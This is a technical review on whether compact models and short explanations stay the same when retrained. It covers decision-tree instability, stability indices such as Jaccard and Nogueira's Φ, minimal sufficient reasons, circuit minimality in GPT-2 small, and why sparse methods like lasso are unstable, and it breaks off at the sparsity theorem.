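# Do simpler models give more reproducible explanations? Compactness, stability and accuracy under retraining

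## Simple models, their explanations, and what changes on retraining

A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases, such as turning a patient's measurements into a diagnosis or a driver's record into an insurance premium. An explanation is a human-readable account of how the model reaches its outputs. Some models, such as a short decision tree or a formula with five terms, are small enough to read and serve as their own explanation. For larger models, analysts compute an explanation afterwards, often a ranking of the inputs (the "features") by how much each contributed. People trust small models and short explanations more, partly because they assume that retraining would produce much the same result. This is true of some simple models and badly wrong for others, and it depends a good deal on what changes between one training and the next.

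### One more example

*Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning* (Dwyer and Holte, 2007) shows two decision trees that C4.5, a standard tree-growing algorithm, built from medical records on lymphography (imaging of the lymphatic system). Both trees separate the diagnosis "malign lymph" from "metastases". The first was trained on 106 examples, and the second on the same examples plus one more picked at random. The first tree starts with feature A and has five decision nodes. The second has nine and starts with feature D, which the first tree tests only at the third step of one branch. Only one path from top to bottom applies the same tests in both trees, and the order is reversed, with A, B, D in one and D, B, A in the other. A patient whose record follows any other path gets a different reason for the diagnosis.

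Dwyer and Holte give no error rates for this pair. But Leo Breiman (2001), a statistician who had helped invent the tree algorithm CART, found in his own experiments that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on test data.

These changes matter little to a user who wants only the prediction, but they matter to one who relies on the tree for an explanation. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal cases. One of its splits singled out District N, and he heard a judge remark afterward, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." A refit on slightly different records might have put another variable in that place and led the judges to blame something else. Dwyer and Holte quote a similar story from the researcher Peter Turney, about engineers who used trees to find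 the causes of low yield in a factory. The engineers had good reason to think the causes were fairly constant, so they lost confidence in the trees, however accurate, when each batch of data produced a radically different one.

An auditor approves a particular model structure, which retraining may replace. For this reason, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, argue that analysts should add a "stability impact assessment" to their usual accuracy tests and examine how much the explanation varies with their choices in collecting and preparing the data.

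The lymphography trees, from a dataset of 142 usable records, are only an illustration. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, grew large collections of trees on resampled data for six medical problems and counted how often each feature came first. With 35,954 trauma patients, every tree began with the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness. With 569 breast tumour samples, the most common first feature appeared in 39% of the trees and the runner-up in 22%. Sample size probably accounts for part of this difference in stability, but redundancy may account for more, since the breast data include several nearly equivalent measurements of the same cell nuclei (radius, perimeter, area), which can easily replace one another as the first feature.

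Very small trees can stay the same on retraining. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model that builds a separate tree, at most two levels deep, for each feature. The whole tree matched across all five refits for 71% of the 376 features from 24 datasets. This figure slightly overstates the agreement, because trees with no splits count as matching.

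### The models and the explanation methods

A decision tree sends each case through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The path it takes explains the prediction. C4.5 and CART build trees greedily, by picking the single test that best separates the training examples, splitting the data on it, and repeating the process within each part. A rule list is an ordered set of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case.

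A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, so its explanation is the sign and size of the coefficients. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the training data. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, λΣβⱼ², which shrinks them all but in practice sets none to zero. Lasso penalises their absolute values instead, λΣ|βⱼ|, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so Lasso selects features as well as weighting them.

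The larger models are not readable in this way. A random forest takes a vote among many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data with a random subset of features available at each split. Boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error.

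Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, thinks he underrated simple models. She argues that CART relies on heuristics, and that on noisy tabular data a properly optimised tree or additive model, small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, often predicts about as well as anything else. If she is right, simple models are candidates for serious use, which makes their behaviour on retraining more important.

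Attribution methods score how much each feature contributed to a prediction, for models that nobody can read directly. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the change a feature makes to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could enter. LIME perturbs one input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a small linear model that approximates them near that input.

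### New seed, new data, or a new run of the explanation method

People who report getting "the same explanation again" may have retrained their models in quite different ways. One way is to keep the data and change the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as starting weights and data order. Breiman did this with a small neural network. He restarted training 100 times on the same three-dimensional data and got 32 distinct solutions, which gave different pictures of the data but had about equal test error.

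Changing the data is a harsher test. Bertsimas and Digalakis consider a hospital that trains a tree on its existing patient records and retrains it when more arrive. In their sarcoma data, doubling the number of records changed the tree from depth four with five features to depth two with two features. The new records came from the same population as the old. When the population has shifted, the explanation should change to some extent, and it would be a fault if it didn't. Studies of model updates do not always include such a shift. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, were motivated by insurers' need to keep up with a changing market, but they emulated the update with a procedure for data without time stamps, so the second model was trained on a larger sample rather than a later one.

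One can also rerun the explanation method without retraining the model. LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same model and input can rank the features differently. This disagreement comes from LIME's sampling and doesn't show whether the model would stay much the same after retraining.

Published experiments often mix the effects of changing the seed with those of changing the data. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, show four very different trees from runs that vary "only the random seed". However, their optimiser learns from a few dozen labelled rows and begins with a random handful, so changing the seed in effect gives each tree a new sample. Terminology also varies. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, use "reproducibility" only for a rerun on the same data and "stability"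 for sensitivity to random changes in data or algorithm. Reproducibility in the broader sense, or stability under retraining, means how similar the explanations are across retrained models, whether the seed or the data changed.

The distinction between seeds and samples matters most for simple models, because many of them do not depend on a seed. The ridge objective is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum that any correct solver will find. Ordinary least squares also has a unique solution if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, and so does Lasso outside special cases such as two identical features. Greedy tree algorithms may not find the best tree, but they follow fixed steps, and a seed matters only if the software uses one to break ties. Apart from these exceptions, retraining any of these models on the same data gives identical explanations.

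That match is real but almost uninformative. C4.5 in its standard mode would return the same five-node tree every time it was trained on those 106 examples, but adding a 107th revealed how easily the tree could change. A comparison that varies only the seed will therefore rank almost any convex or deterministic model above a neural network. This ranking reflects how the optimiser works, but it doesn't establish which model's explanation would change more with next year's data.

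### Stable outputs and stable structure

Predictive stability is how similar a model's outputs are across retraining, and structural stability is how similar its form or explanations are. Dwyer and Holte call predictive stability "semantic", while Guidotti and Ruggieri call the two kinds "extensional" and "intensional" stability, respectively. Researchers measure predictive stability by giving the fitted models the same cases and comparing their outputs. There is no equally obvious way to measure structural stability, and several similarity measures are in use.

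Identical structure guarantees identical predictions, but the reverse does not hold, because changes inside a model can cancel. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, nearly always take the same value. The models 3x₁ and 3x₂ then nearly always make the same prediction, but their explanations cite different features. Côté and Côté saw such cancellation in motor insurance. The prediction for a policyholder hardly moved when the fitted effects of their features hardly moved, but large shifts in those effects did not necessarily lead to large shifts in the prediction.

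Rayegan and colleagues found on a larger scale that outputs can become more stable without the trees' structure doing so. They ran a tree-based optimiser 20 times on each of 127 problems, most of them from software engineering. Better settings raised the number of test cases on which the 20 runs agreed from 364 to 1,740 of 12,700, compared with the default settings, but the overlap in the features the trees used stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that structural instability is largely irreducible and need not be fixed, and they warn against reading any single tree as the explanation of a recommendation. That is reasonable for a user who acts only on the recommendation. But the engineers looking for the causes of low yield were reading the tree itself, so better agreement on outputs would have helped them little.

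### Two expectations about simplicity

The usual argument that simple models should vary less is based on splitting prediction error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains on average because the model class cannot take the right shape. Variance is how much the fitted predictions change from one sample to the next. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, gives an example with 20 points scattered around the parabola y = 2x², with noise of variance 1. A tenth-degree polynomial fits the points closely but oscillates between them, and it would oscillate differently if fitted to another 20 points. A straight line would change little with the new points, but it is too simple to fit the curve.

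In least-squares regression with the x-values held fixed, the variance of the fitted values, averaged over the training points, is σ²p/n, where σ² is the noise variance, p the number of coefficients and n the number of examples. In Breiman's example, this is 0.55 for the tenth-degree polynomial (11 coefficients), 0.15 for a parabola (3) and 0.10 for a line (2).

The insurance results fit this view in part. Côté and Côté compared four kinds of model:

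- a generalised linear model, the traditional tool of insurance pricing;
- a generalised additive model, which allows a smooth curve for each numerical feature;
- an explainable boosting machine, which builds such curves, and some pairwise interactions, out of many small trees;
- XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree system.

On a dataset of 163,212 policyholders, the linear model's structure and predictions changed least after the update, but it had the worst average rank for accuracy. XGBoost's predictions changed most on average. More flexible models did not always have less stable structures, as the additive model's structure was less stable than that of the more flexible boosting machine. In the claim frequency models, this was mainly because the additive model's curve for vehicle age fluctuated among the few very old vehicles.

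The linear model in this comparison kept every feature, whereas the boosting machine had to select its interactions. Most of the interactions that added heavily to the boosting machine's instability appeared in only one of the two fits.

The opposite expectation, that simple models should vary more, comes from the choices made in fitting them. Breiman called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can make large changes in the models it produces. Choosing the best five of 30 candidate features means selecting from about 140,000 subsets, and usually many of them fit within 1% of the best one. Later authors call the set of near-best models the Rashomon set. A slight change in the data can make a different subset the best. A tree makes a similar choice at every node, and a different split at the root affects the lower splits because each then works on a different part of the data.

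Breiman classes subset selection, CART and neural networks as unstable, and ridge regression and k-nearest neighbours as stable. The stable methods are not always the simpler ones. K-nearest neighbours predicts from the most similar stored examples, so it has to keep the entire dataset, which makes it one of the least compact models.

Both expectations can be right, partly because variance in the textbook sense concerns predictions, and a five-feature model's predictions may stay steady even when retraining replaces three of its features. Extreme compactness can also restore structural stability, but with some loss of accuracy. *Optimal Survival Trees*, a 2020 paper on trees for survival data, points out that a greedy tree with one split may pick the same split from every version of the data and still be inaccurate if the data require three levels. Simplicity can also be measured in more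 than one way. A regression on five features selected from 30 has fewer coefficients than a ridge model that keeps all 30, but fitting it involves choosing among about 140,000 possible subsets, while ridge selects no subset.

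## How compactness and reproducibility are measured

Researchers usually measure compactness by counting the parts of a model or explanation. For models that people can read directly, Guidotti and Ruggieri count the features that appear in at least one split of a tree, in at least one rule, or with a non-zero coefficient in a linear model. They also count the nodes of a tree, the rules in a rule set, and the total number of conditions in those rules, since three rules with six conditions each take longer to read than five rules with one condition each. When a text classifier gives every word a relevance score, analysts can shorten the explanation by keeping only the k highest-scoring words.

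In a neural network, a circuit is a subset of the components and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour. Its size is the number of components (nodes) or connections (edges), and the result depends heavily on which unit is counted. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Their circuit has 26 attention heads, the units that move information from one word position to another. That is 18% of the model's 144 heads, but Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at every word position.

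### Minimal sufficient reasons

The number of features in an explanation doesn't show whether all of them are needed. An explanation is minimal if nothing can be removed from it without defeating its purpose, which somebody has to specify. A five-feature explanation that needs only three of its features is therefore not minimal, while a 40-feature explanation that needs all 40 is.

In formal explanation research, which uses logic and automated proof, the job is to guarantee a prediction. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, call a set S of features sufficient for an input x if holding those features at their values in x keeps the prediction the same, whatever the other features do within a chosen distance of x:

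f(x_S ; x̃_rest) = f(x) for every x̃ in that neighbourhood.

The full set of features is trivially sufficient, so the sets of interest are minimal ones. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient, and cardinally minimal if no other sufficient set has fewer features. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) lists "abductive explanation", "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason" as equivalent names for a subset-minimal sufficient set.

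Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone with a high income and low debts. For an applicant with all three, {guarantor} and {income, debts} are each a sufficient reason for approval. Neither set would remain sufficient if a feature were removed, though only {guarantor} is cardinally minimal. The usual algorithm starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time, keeping any that are needed for sufficiency. It ends with {income, debts} if it tries to remove the guarantor first, but with {guarantor} if it starts with income. Two analysts with the same model and applicant could therefore report disjoint explanations, both provably minimal, even without retraining.

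Requiring the smallest set leaves fewer possible explanations, although ties can remain, and takes far more computation. The one-at-a-time algorithm needs one sufficiency check per feature, whereas finding the smallest set can take exponentially many checks in a general neural network, and each check is itself NP-hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class most theorists believe is harder than NP, and *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) cites the corresponding hardness result for logical formulas. Bassan and colleagues avoid this computation only for networks that add up a separate function of each feature. In these networks, they can rank the features by how far each could push the prediction towards the opposite class, then find the smallest set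 by binary search. For other networks, researchers mostly settle for subset-minimal explanations, whose content depends on the order in which features are removed.

### Minimal circuits

A circuit's job is to reproduce the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues write F(C) for the average margin by which the correct name beats the wrong one when only the circuit C runs normally and average activations replace everything else. With M for the whole model, they set three criteria:

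- faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small;
- completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit, so that circuit and model still match after both lose the same parts;
- minimality: for every component v there is some set K of other components for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so that v matters at least once K is gone.

The criterion uses K to account for redundancy. A model might have two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the whole task. One alone is faithful and half the size of the pair, but incomplete. The two together are complete, and they meet Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion because each component matters once the other sub-circuit is removed. But the pair is not minimal in the stricter sense of the lender's example, because deleting an entire sub-circuit would not reduce performance. Applying that stricter sense would leave a smaller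 explanation that omits an arbitrary half of what the model does.

GPT-2 small has such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads took over, and the margin fell by only 5%. Their circuit reached 87% of the full model's margin of 3.56, and every component passed the minimality criterion, with an effect of at least 1% of that margin. The circuit failed on completeness, because a deliberate search found sets K for which it differed from the model by as much as 3.09. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was more faithful to the full model (a gap of 0.1 against 0.46), but even random choices of K showed that it was incomplete. A good faithfulness score is therefore poor evidence that a compact circuit contains all the relevant parts.

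*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the three criteria conflict and that there may be no circuit that satisfies them all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that circuits usually explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour and are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), some researchers call minimality "sparsity", which is confusing because it suggests that any small circuit is minimal.

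Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned minimality into a statistical test on edges. They remove an edge e and measure the average change in the circuit's score, δ(e, C) = E|s(C) − s(C without e)|. For comparison, they add random paths to the circuit, which presumably do nothing useful, and measure the change when they remove an edge from one of those. An edge fails if removing it does not change the score clearly more than removing an edge from a random path. Wang and colleagues' circuit failed the test, and about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. In a published circuit for a task about comparing years, about half could be removed. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test found no superfluous edge. One circuit that passed, for completing Python documentation,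 could still lose a few edges harmlessly.

Removing parts one at a time can also leave a circuit larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy model with two binary inputs and six components, whose outputs are combined by exclusive-or (the result is 1 if an odd number of them are 1). The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0. The matching pairs cancel, so the model outputs x₂ and the first component alone would be enough. But a procedure that starts from the full model and deletes single components can remove only the constant 0, because deleting any other component changes the output. It therefore stops at five components. Hadad and colleagues call such a circuit locally minimal, and reserve "subset-minimal" for one from which no group of parts can be removed either. This problem doesn't arise in the lender's example,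 because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, whereas adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Checking every group of components would show whether a circuit is subset-minimal, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million groups.

### Comparing sets and rankings

To measure reproducibility, researchers retrain the model several times, extract an explanation from each version, and compare the explanations in pairs or all together. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, has a small example that serves for several measures. Two runs of a selection procedure rank ten features as follows:

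- run 1: 9, 7, 2, 1, 3, 10, 8, 4, 5, 6
- run 2: 3, 7, 9, 10, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1, 5

The top three features in the two rankings are {9, 7, 2} and {3, 7, 9}, which share two features. In the table, n is the number of features available, a and b are the sizes of the two sets, r is the number of features they share, and r_d is the number that appear in the first d places of both rankings.

| Measure | Formula | Kuncheva's example |
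|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity, top 3 | r / (a + b − r) | 0.50 |
| Correlation of 0/1 vectors, top 3 | (nr − ab) / √(ab(n − a)(n − b)) | 0.52 |
| Average overlap, top 3 | (1/3)(r₁/1 + r₂/2 + r₃/3) | 0.39 |
| Kendall's tau, all ten | (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs | 0.47 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of items the two sets share, divided by the number found in either. The correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two explanations, each written as a row of n ones and zeros with a one for each feature in use. Average overlap gives extra weight to the top of the list, and it is lower here because the two runs rank different features first. Kendall's tau depends only on order, and of the 45 pairs of features, 33 come in the same order in both runs and 12 in the opposite order. Gan and colleagues use a version for the top k places, which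 needs added penalties for features that appear in only one list.

Averaging over all pairs of models extends any of these measures to more than two models. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 stability measures and warned that researchers may come to favour whichever one makes their method look best. They proposed five requirements. A measure should work for sets of different sizes, fall whenever the selection of features becomes more variable, have fixed bounds, reach its maximum if and only if all the sets are identical, and have the same expected value, conveniently zero, whenever the sets are random. None of the 15 measures met all five requirements. Nogueira and Brown (2016), in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, had earlier recommended the correlation of 0/1 vectors, but they now refer readers to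 the 2018 article.

The new index works from frequencies. Let p_f be the share of the M models that use feature f, and k̄ the average number of features per model. Then

Φ = 1 − [average over features of s_f²] / [(k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n)], with s_f² = (M/(M − 1)) p_f(1 − p_f).

The variance s_f² is zero when all the models use feature f or all leave it out, and largest when half of them use it. The denominator is the average variance expected if every model had drawn its features at random. In Kuncheva's example, the two runs disagree only about features 2 and 3, each of which has s² = 0.5. The average over ten features is therefore 0.1, the denominator is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and Φ = 1 − 0.1/0.21 = 0.52. This equals the correlation in the table, and also Kuncheva's own index, (rn − k²)/(k(n − k)), as it must when every set has the same size k.

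Φ also equals Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among raters, if the models are treated as raters who sort the features into "used" and "not used". Nogueira and colleagues adopt the scale customarily used with kappa, in which a value below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent. Those thresholds are a convention from another field, and an auditor may reasonably want more than 0.75. The link to kappa also provides a confidence interval, which is more useful than the thresholds because a stability score from ten retrained models is only an estimate.

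None of these measures accounts for features that can stand in for one another. If one tree uses the radius of a cell nucleus and the next uses its perimeter, the two choices count as a complete disagreement, although a doctor would hardly notice the change. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that give credit for similar features. Across all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, the adjusted measures gave very different results from the unadjusted one. Neither result is wrong, because the change does matter to someone who has to decide which measurement to pay for. Sparse autoencoders pose a similar problem. Their features are directions rather than named columns, so researchers have to match them by the angle between them before counting any overlap.

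### Flip rate

Some explanations end in a statement rather than a list, for example that a certain feature comes first or that the early layers of a network do the work. The flip rate is the probability that two models picked at random give different statements. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, computes it as

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where n_c is the number of cases that yield statement c and N the total. If seven of ten retrained trees start with one feature and three with another, F = 1 − (42 + 6)/90 = 0.47. Mahale varied the analyst's settings on a single fixed model and did not retrain it, but the formula is the same in both situations.

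F cannot exceed about 1 − 1/c when there are c possible statements and many cases, so vague statements flip less often by construction. Mahale's coarsest summary of a circuit allowed two statements and flipped in 39.5% of pairs, while the finest produced twelve and flipped in 76.8%. The two rates are much closer when each is divided by its maximum (50% and 92%), which gives 79% and 84%.

### Scores on words

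When an explanation gives every word a numerical score, reducing it to a set of words loses information. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, by Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, compares two measures that use the scores themselves, based on explanations from 100 language models that differed only in their random seed. The first measure is a signal-to-noise ratio, calculated for each text. The signal is the variance, across words, of each word's average score across models. The noise is the variance of each word's score across models, averaged over the words. The second measure correlates each model's explanation with the mean explanation and averages the results.

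Two models and a four-word text are enough to show that the two measures differ. In each case below, the mean explanation is (1, 2, 3, 4).

| Case | Model A | Model B | Signal-to-noise ratio | Average correlation with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Two words swapped between models | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0, 3, 2, 5 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| Shifted by 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

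In the first case, both models rank the same words highest. In the second, model A ranks the third word highest and model B the fourth, but the signal-to-noise ratio is unchanged because swapping two models' scores for a word changes neither the word's mean nor its variance. The correlation does reflect this disagreement. In the third case, the models rank the words in the same order but give each one very different scores. The correlation doesn't distinguish this from the first case, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change it.

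Bogaert and colleagues prefer to compare many settings with the correlation and to show the absolute differences with box plots of individual words. That seems the right choice for a reader who wants to know which words drove a decision. The ratio has further drawbacks. It averages the noise over words, which hides whether one word or all of them are unstable, and it grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. It is also biased upwards when there are few models, because chance errors in the mean scores count as signal. For the correlation, an explanation will resemble a mean that includes it, so Bogaert and colleagues compute the mean from 90% of the models and correlate it with the remaining 10%, in rotation. They average the correlations after the transformation z = arctanh(ρ), which makes them roughly normal. They then convert z̄ ± 2σ/√m back with tanh to get a confidence interval,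 where σ is the standard deviation of the z-values and m is the number of models.

### How size contaminates the scores

The length of an explanation affects many of these measures even when retraining has no systematic effect at all. Suppose two models each pick k of n features completely at random. Any feature in one set has a chance k/n of being in the other, so they share k²/n features on average. Their union then has about 2k − k²/n members, and the Jaccard similarity is about

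(k²/n) / (2k − k²/n) = k / (2n − k).

The chance-corrected index comes out at zero in every case, since random picks give an average s_f² equal to the denominator of Φ. For n = 100:

| Features picked (k) | Shared by chance | Jaccard by chance | Chance-corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 95 | 90.25 | 0.90 | 0 |

Two sets of 95 features out of 100 must share at least 90, so their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.90 even if the features are chosen at random. Set size also distorts the measure in more realistic cases. If two five-feature models drawn from the same 100 features share three, their Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Two 50-feature models that share 30 also score 30/70, or 0.43. The corrected index is (300 − 25)/475 = 0.58 for the small pair and (3,000 − 2,500)/2,500 = 0.20 for the large one. Raw Jaccard similarity therefore understates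 the stability of compact explanations relative to long ones, and a finding that larger models are more stable on this measure may reflect only the number of features selected.

The correction is less useful when n is very large. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in Mahale's analysis, and two random circuits of 200 edges, the median size, would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.003. Mahale's circuits averaged 0.14, which is about 45 times as high but still a low overlap. With so many edges, almost any method that responds to the model at all will beat chance.

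Circuit size can distort flip rates in the same direction. Mahale turned each circuit into a statement about which layers perform the computation and how spread out the circuit is. A random circuit of 1,000 edges or more includes all 156 of the model's heads and other components, so it always produces the same statement and its flip rate is zero. With all sizes pooled, random circuits had a lower flip rate (0.68) than circuits found by the discovery methods (0.73). Among circuits of equal size, random circuits had a higher flip rate (0.42) than discovered ones (0.27).

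Measuring how much a model's size varies has the opposite bias and favours small models. Guidotti and Ruggieri varied the minimum number of cases that C4.5 needs to split a node, which controls how large a tree can grow, and trained 50 trees at each setting. The standard deviation of the number of nodes rose with the mean, and the same happened with the number of rules in rule sets. They read this as a sign that compactness and stability go together, but part of the rise is unavoidable because small trees have less room to vary. A binary tree with at most three nodes has either one or three, so the standard deviation cannot be much above 1, while a tree with hundreds of nodes can vary by dozens. If trees of 200 nodes typically vary by 20 and trees of 20 nodes by two, both vary by 10%. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes this effect of size, though Guidotti and Ruggieri plot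 the raw value.

A steady number of features is also little evidence that the features are the same. As they point out, two models can use the same number of features and have none in common. When they compared the features themselves by correlation, the link between compactness and stability disappeared across all their experiments combined. When no features or cases were selected beforehand, the more stable models tended to use more features. The same experiments can therefore support either expectation about simple models, depending on which measure is used.

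Predictive stability needs a similar correction, for accuracy instead of size. Two models that are each right on 95% of cases, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). In Mahale's data, agreement between pairs of circuits on which examples they got right rose from 52% to 92% as the circuits grew and became more accurate, but kappa never exceeded 0.05.

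### Perfectly stable and worthless

An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the first five columns of the spreadsheet scores 1 on both Jaccard similarity and Φ, and has a flip rate of 0. Refining the formula can't prevent this, because Nogueira and colleagues rightly require a measure to reach its maximum whenever all the sets are identical. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. Ridge regression keeps every feature, so it uses the same features after every retraining, and only the sizes, signs or order of its coefficients can change. Gan and colleagues also tested clustering, which groups cases without using the right answers. On one breast cancer dataset, all the methods had zero accuracy but produced moderately stable groups.

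A stability score is meaningful only alongside a measure of the explanation's quality. For a short tree or rule list, the natural measure is accuracy on new cases. An attribution or a circuit describes a separate model, which may be accurate even if the description is wrong, so it also needs a faithfulness score.

Faithfulness also limits how much stability is desirable. If retraining replaces the model 3x₁ with its near-equivalent 3x₂, a faithful explanation has to change from x₁ to x₂. A method that gave both features equal credit each time would be perfectly reproducible but would misdescribe both models.

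## Why choosing few features can make a model unstable

When two features, x₁ and x₂, carry almost the same information, a fitting procedure designed to produce a short explanation keeps one and drops the other. If the two are about equally useful, a small change in the data can reverse the choice, so retraining can replace 3x₁ with 3x₂.

### Two nearly interchangeable features

Suppose two features and an outcome are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. The features correlate at 0.98 with each other, and at 0.71 and 0.70 with the outcome. The first feature alone explains 50.4% of the variance in the outcome and both together explain 50.5%, so there is a good case for leaving one out.

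With a penalty of 0.3, lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights. It gives the first feature a weight of 0.71 − 0.30 = 0.41. The second feature's remaining covariance with the outcome is then 0.70 − 0.98 × 0.41 = 0.298. This is below the 0.3 threshold for entering the model, so the second feature's weight is zero.

Now suppose the two correlations swap in a new sample, to 0.70 and 0.71. The table shows the effect on Lasso, ordinary least squares, ridge with the same penalty, and the elastic net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties (0.15 of each here). The last column is the root-mean-square change in the predictions, in standard deviations of the outcome.

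| Method | Weights before | Weights after | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Lasso | 0.41, 0 | 0, 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Elastic net | 0.29, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Ridge | 0.32, 0.29 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.006 |

The two Lasso explanations have no feature in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. The predictions differ by only 0.08, which is small compared with the model's typical error of 0.77.

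Least squares keeps both features, yet its weights move even more than Lasso's, so keeping every feature is not enough to make a model stable. In least squares, the gap between the two weights is the gap between the features' correlations with the outcome, 0.01, divided by 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. Ridge adds its penalty to the divisor, which raises it to 0.32 and shrinks the gap. Ridge's squared penalty is also lower when the features share the weight. It is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for two weights of 0.2, but 0.16 for a single weight of 0.4. Lasso's absolute penalty is 0.4 in both cases, so it does not favour sharing.

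Such swaps become rarer as the sample grows. If the data are normally distributed, the difference between the two sample correlations has a standard error of about 0.14/√n. With 200 cases, that is 0.01, as large as the true difference, and the weaker feature would have the higher sample correlation in about one sample in six. With 2,000 cases, this would happen in fewer than one sample in a thousand.

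### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave the definition of stability that most of the theory uses. Let A_S be the model that an algorithm fits to a training set S of m examples, A_S∖i the model it fits after example i is removed, and ℓ the loss, a measure of error on a single case. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S∖i, z)| ≤ β for every training set S, every example i and every possible case z.

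In words, removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any case by at most β. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable if β shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

They wanted the definition for its link to generalisation, meaning how well a model does on cases outside its training data. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + 2β + (4mβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

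When β = c/m, the bracket is the constant 4c + M, and the gap between true and training error shrinks like 1/√m. If β stays constant instead, the bracket grows with m and the bound becomes useless. Intuitively, a model that barely depends on any single example can't have been tailored to its training set, so its training error is a fair estimate of its error on new data.

Ridge regression passes this test. For regularised least squares, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λm), where the outcomes lie between 0 and B, κ is the maximum length of a feature vector and λ is the penalty. Their proof also establishes structural stability, which bears on explanations. It shows that removing one example moves the whole weight vector by at most κσ/(2λm), where σ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the prediction.

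Retraining may replace every example, not just one. An inequality by J. Michael Steele, which Bousquet and Elisseeff also use, adds up the effects of single replacements. For ridge, it implies that the standard deviation of each weight across samples of size m is at most κσ/(λ√(2m)). The weights therefore vary less as samples grow, and a heavier penalty tightens the bound. A heavier penalty also pulls the weights towards zero, and Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that a stable algorithm has to accept a significant number of errors on its training data.

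### The sparsity theorem

A model is sparse if most of its weights are zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that no algorithm that discards redundant features can be uniformly stable. They say an algorithm discards redundant features if, whenever two columns of the data are identical, it has an optimal solution that gives at least one of them a weight of zero.

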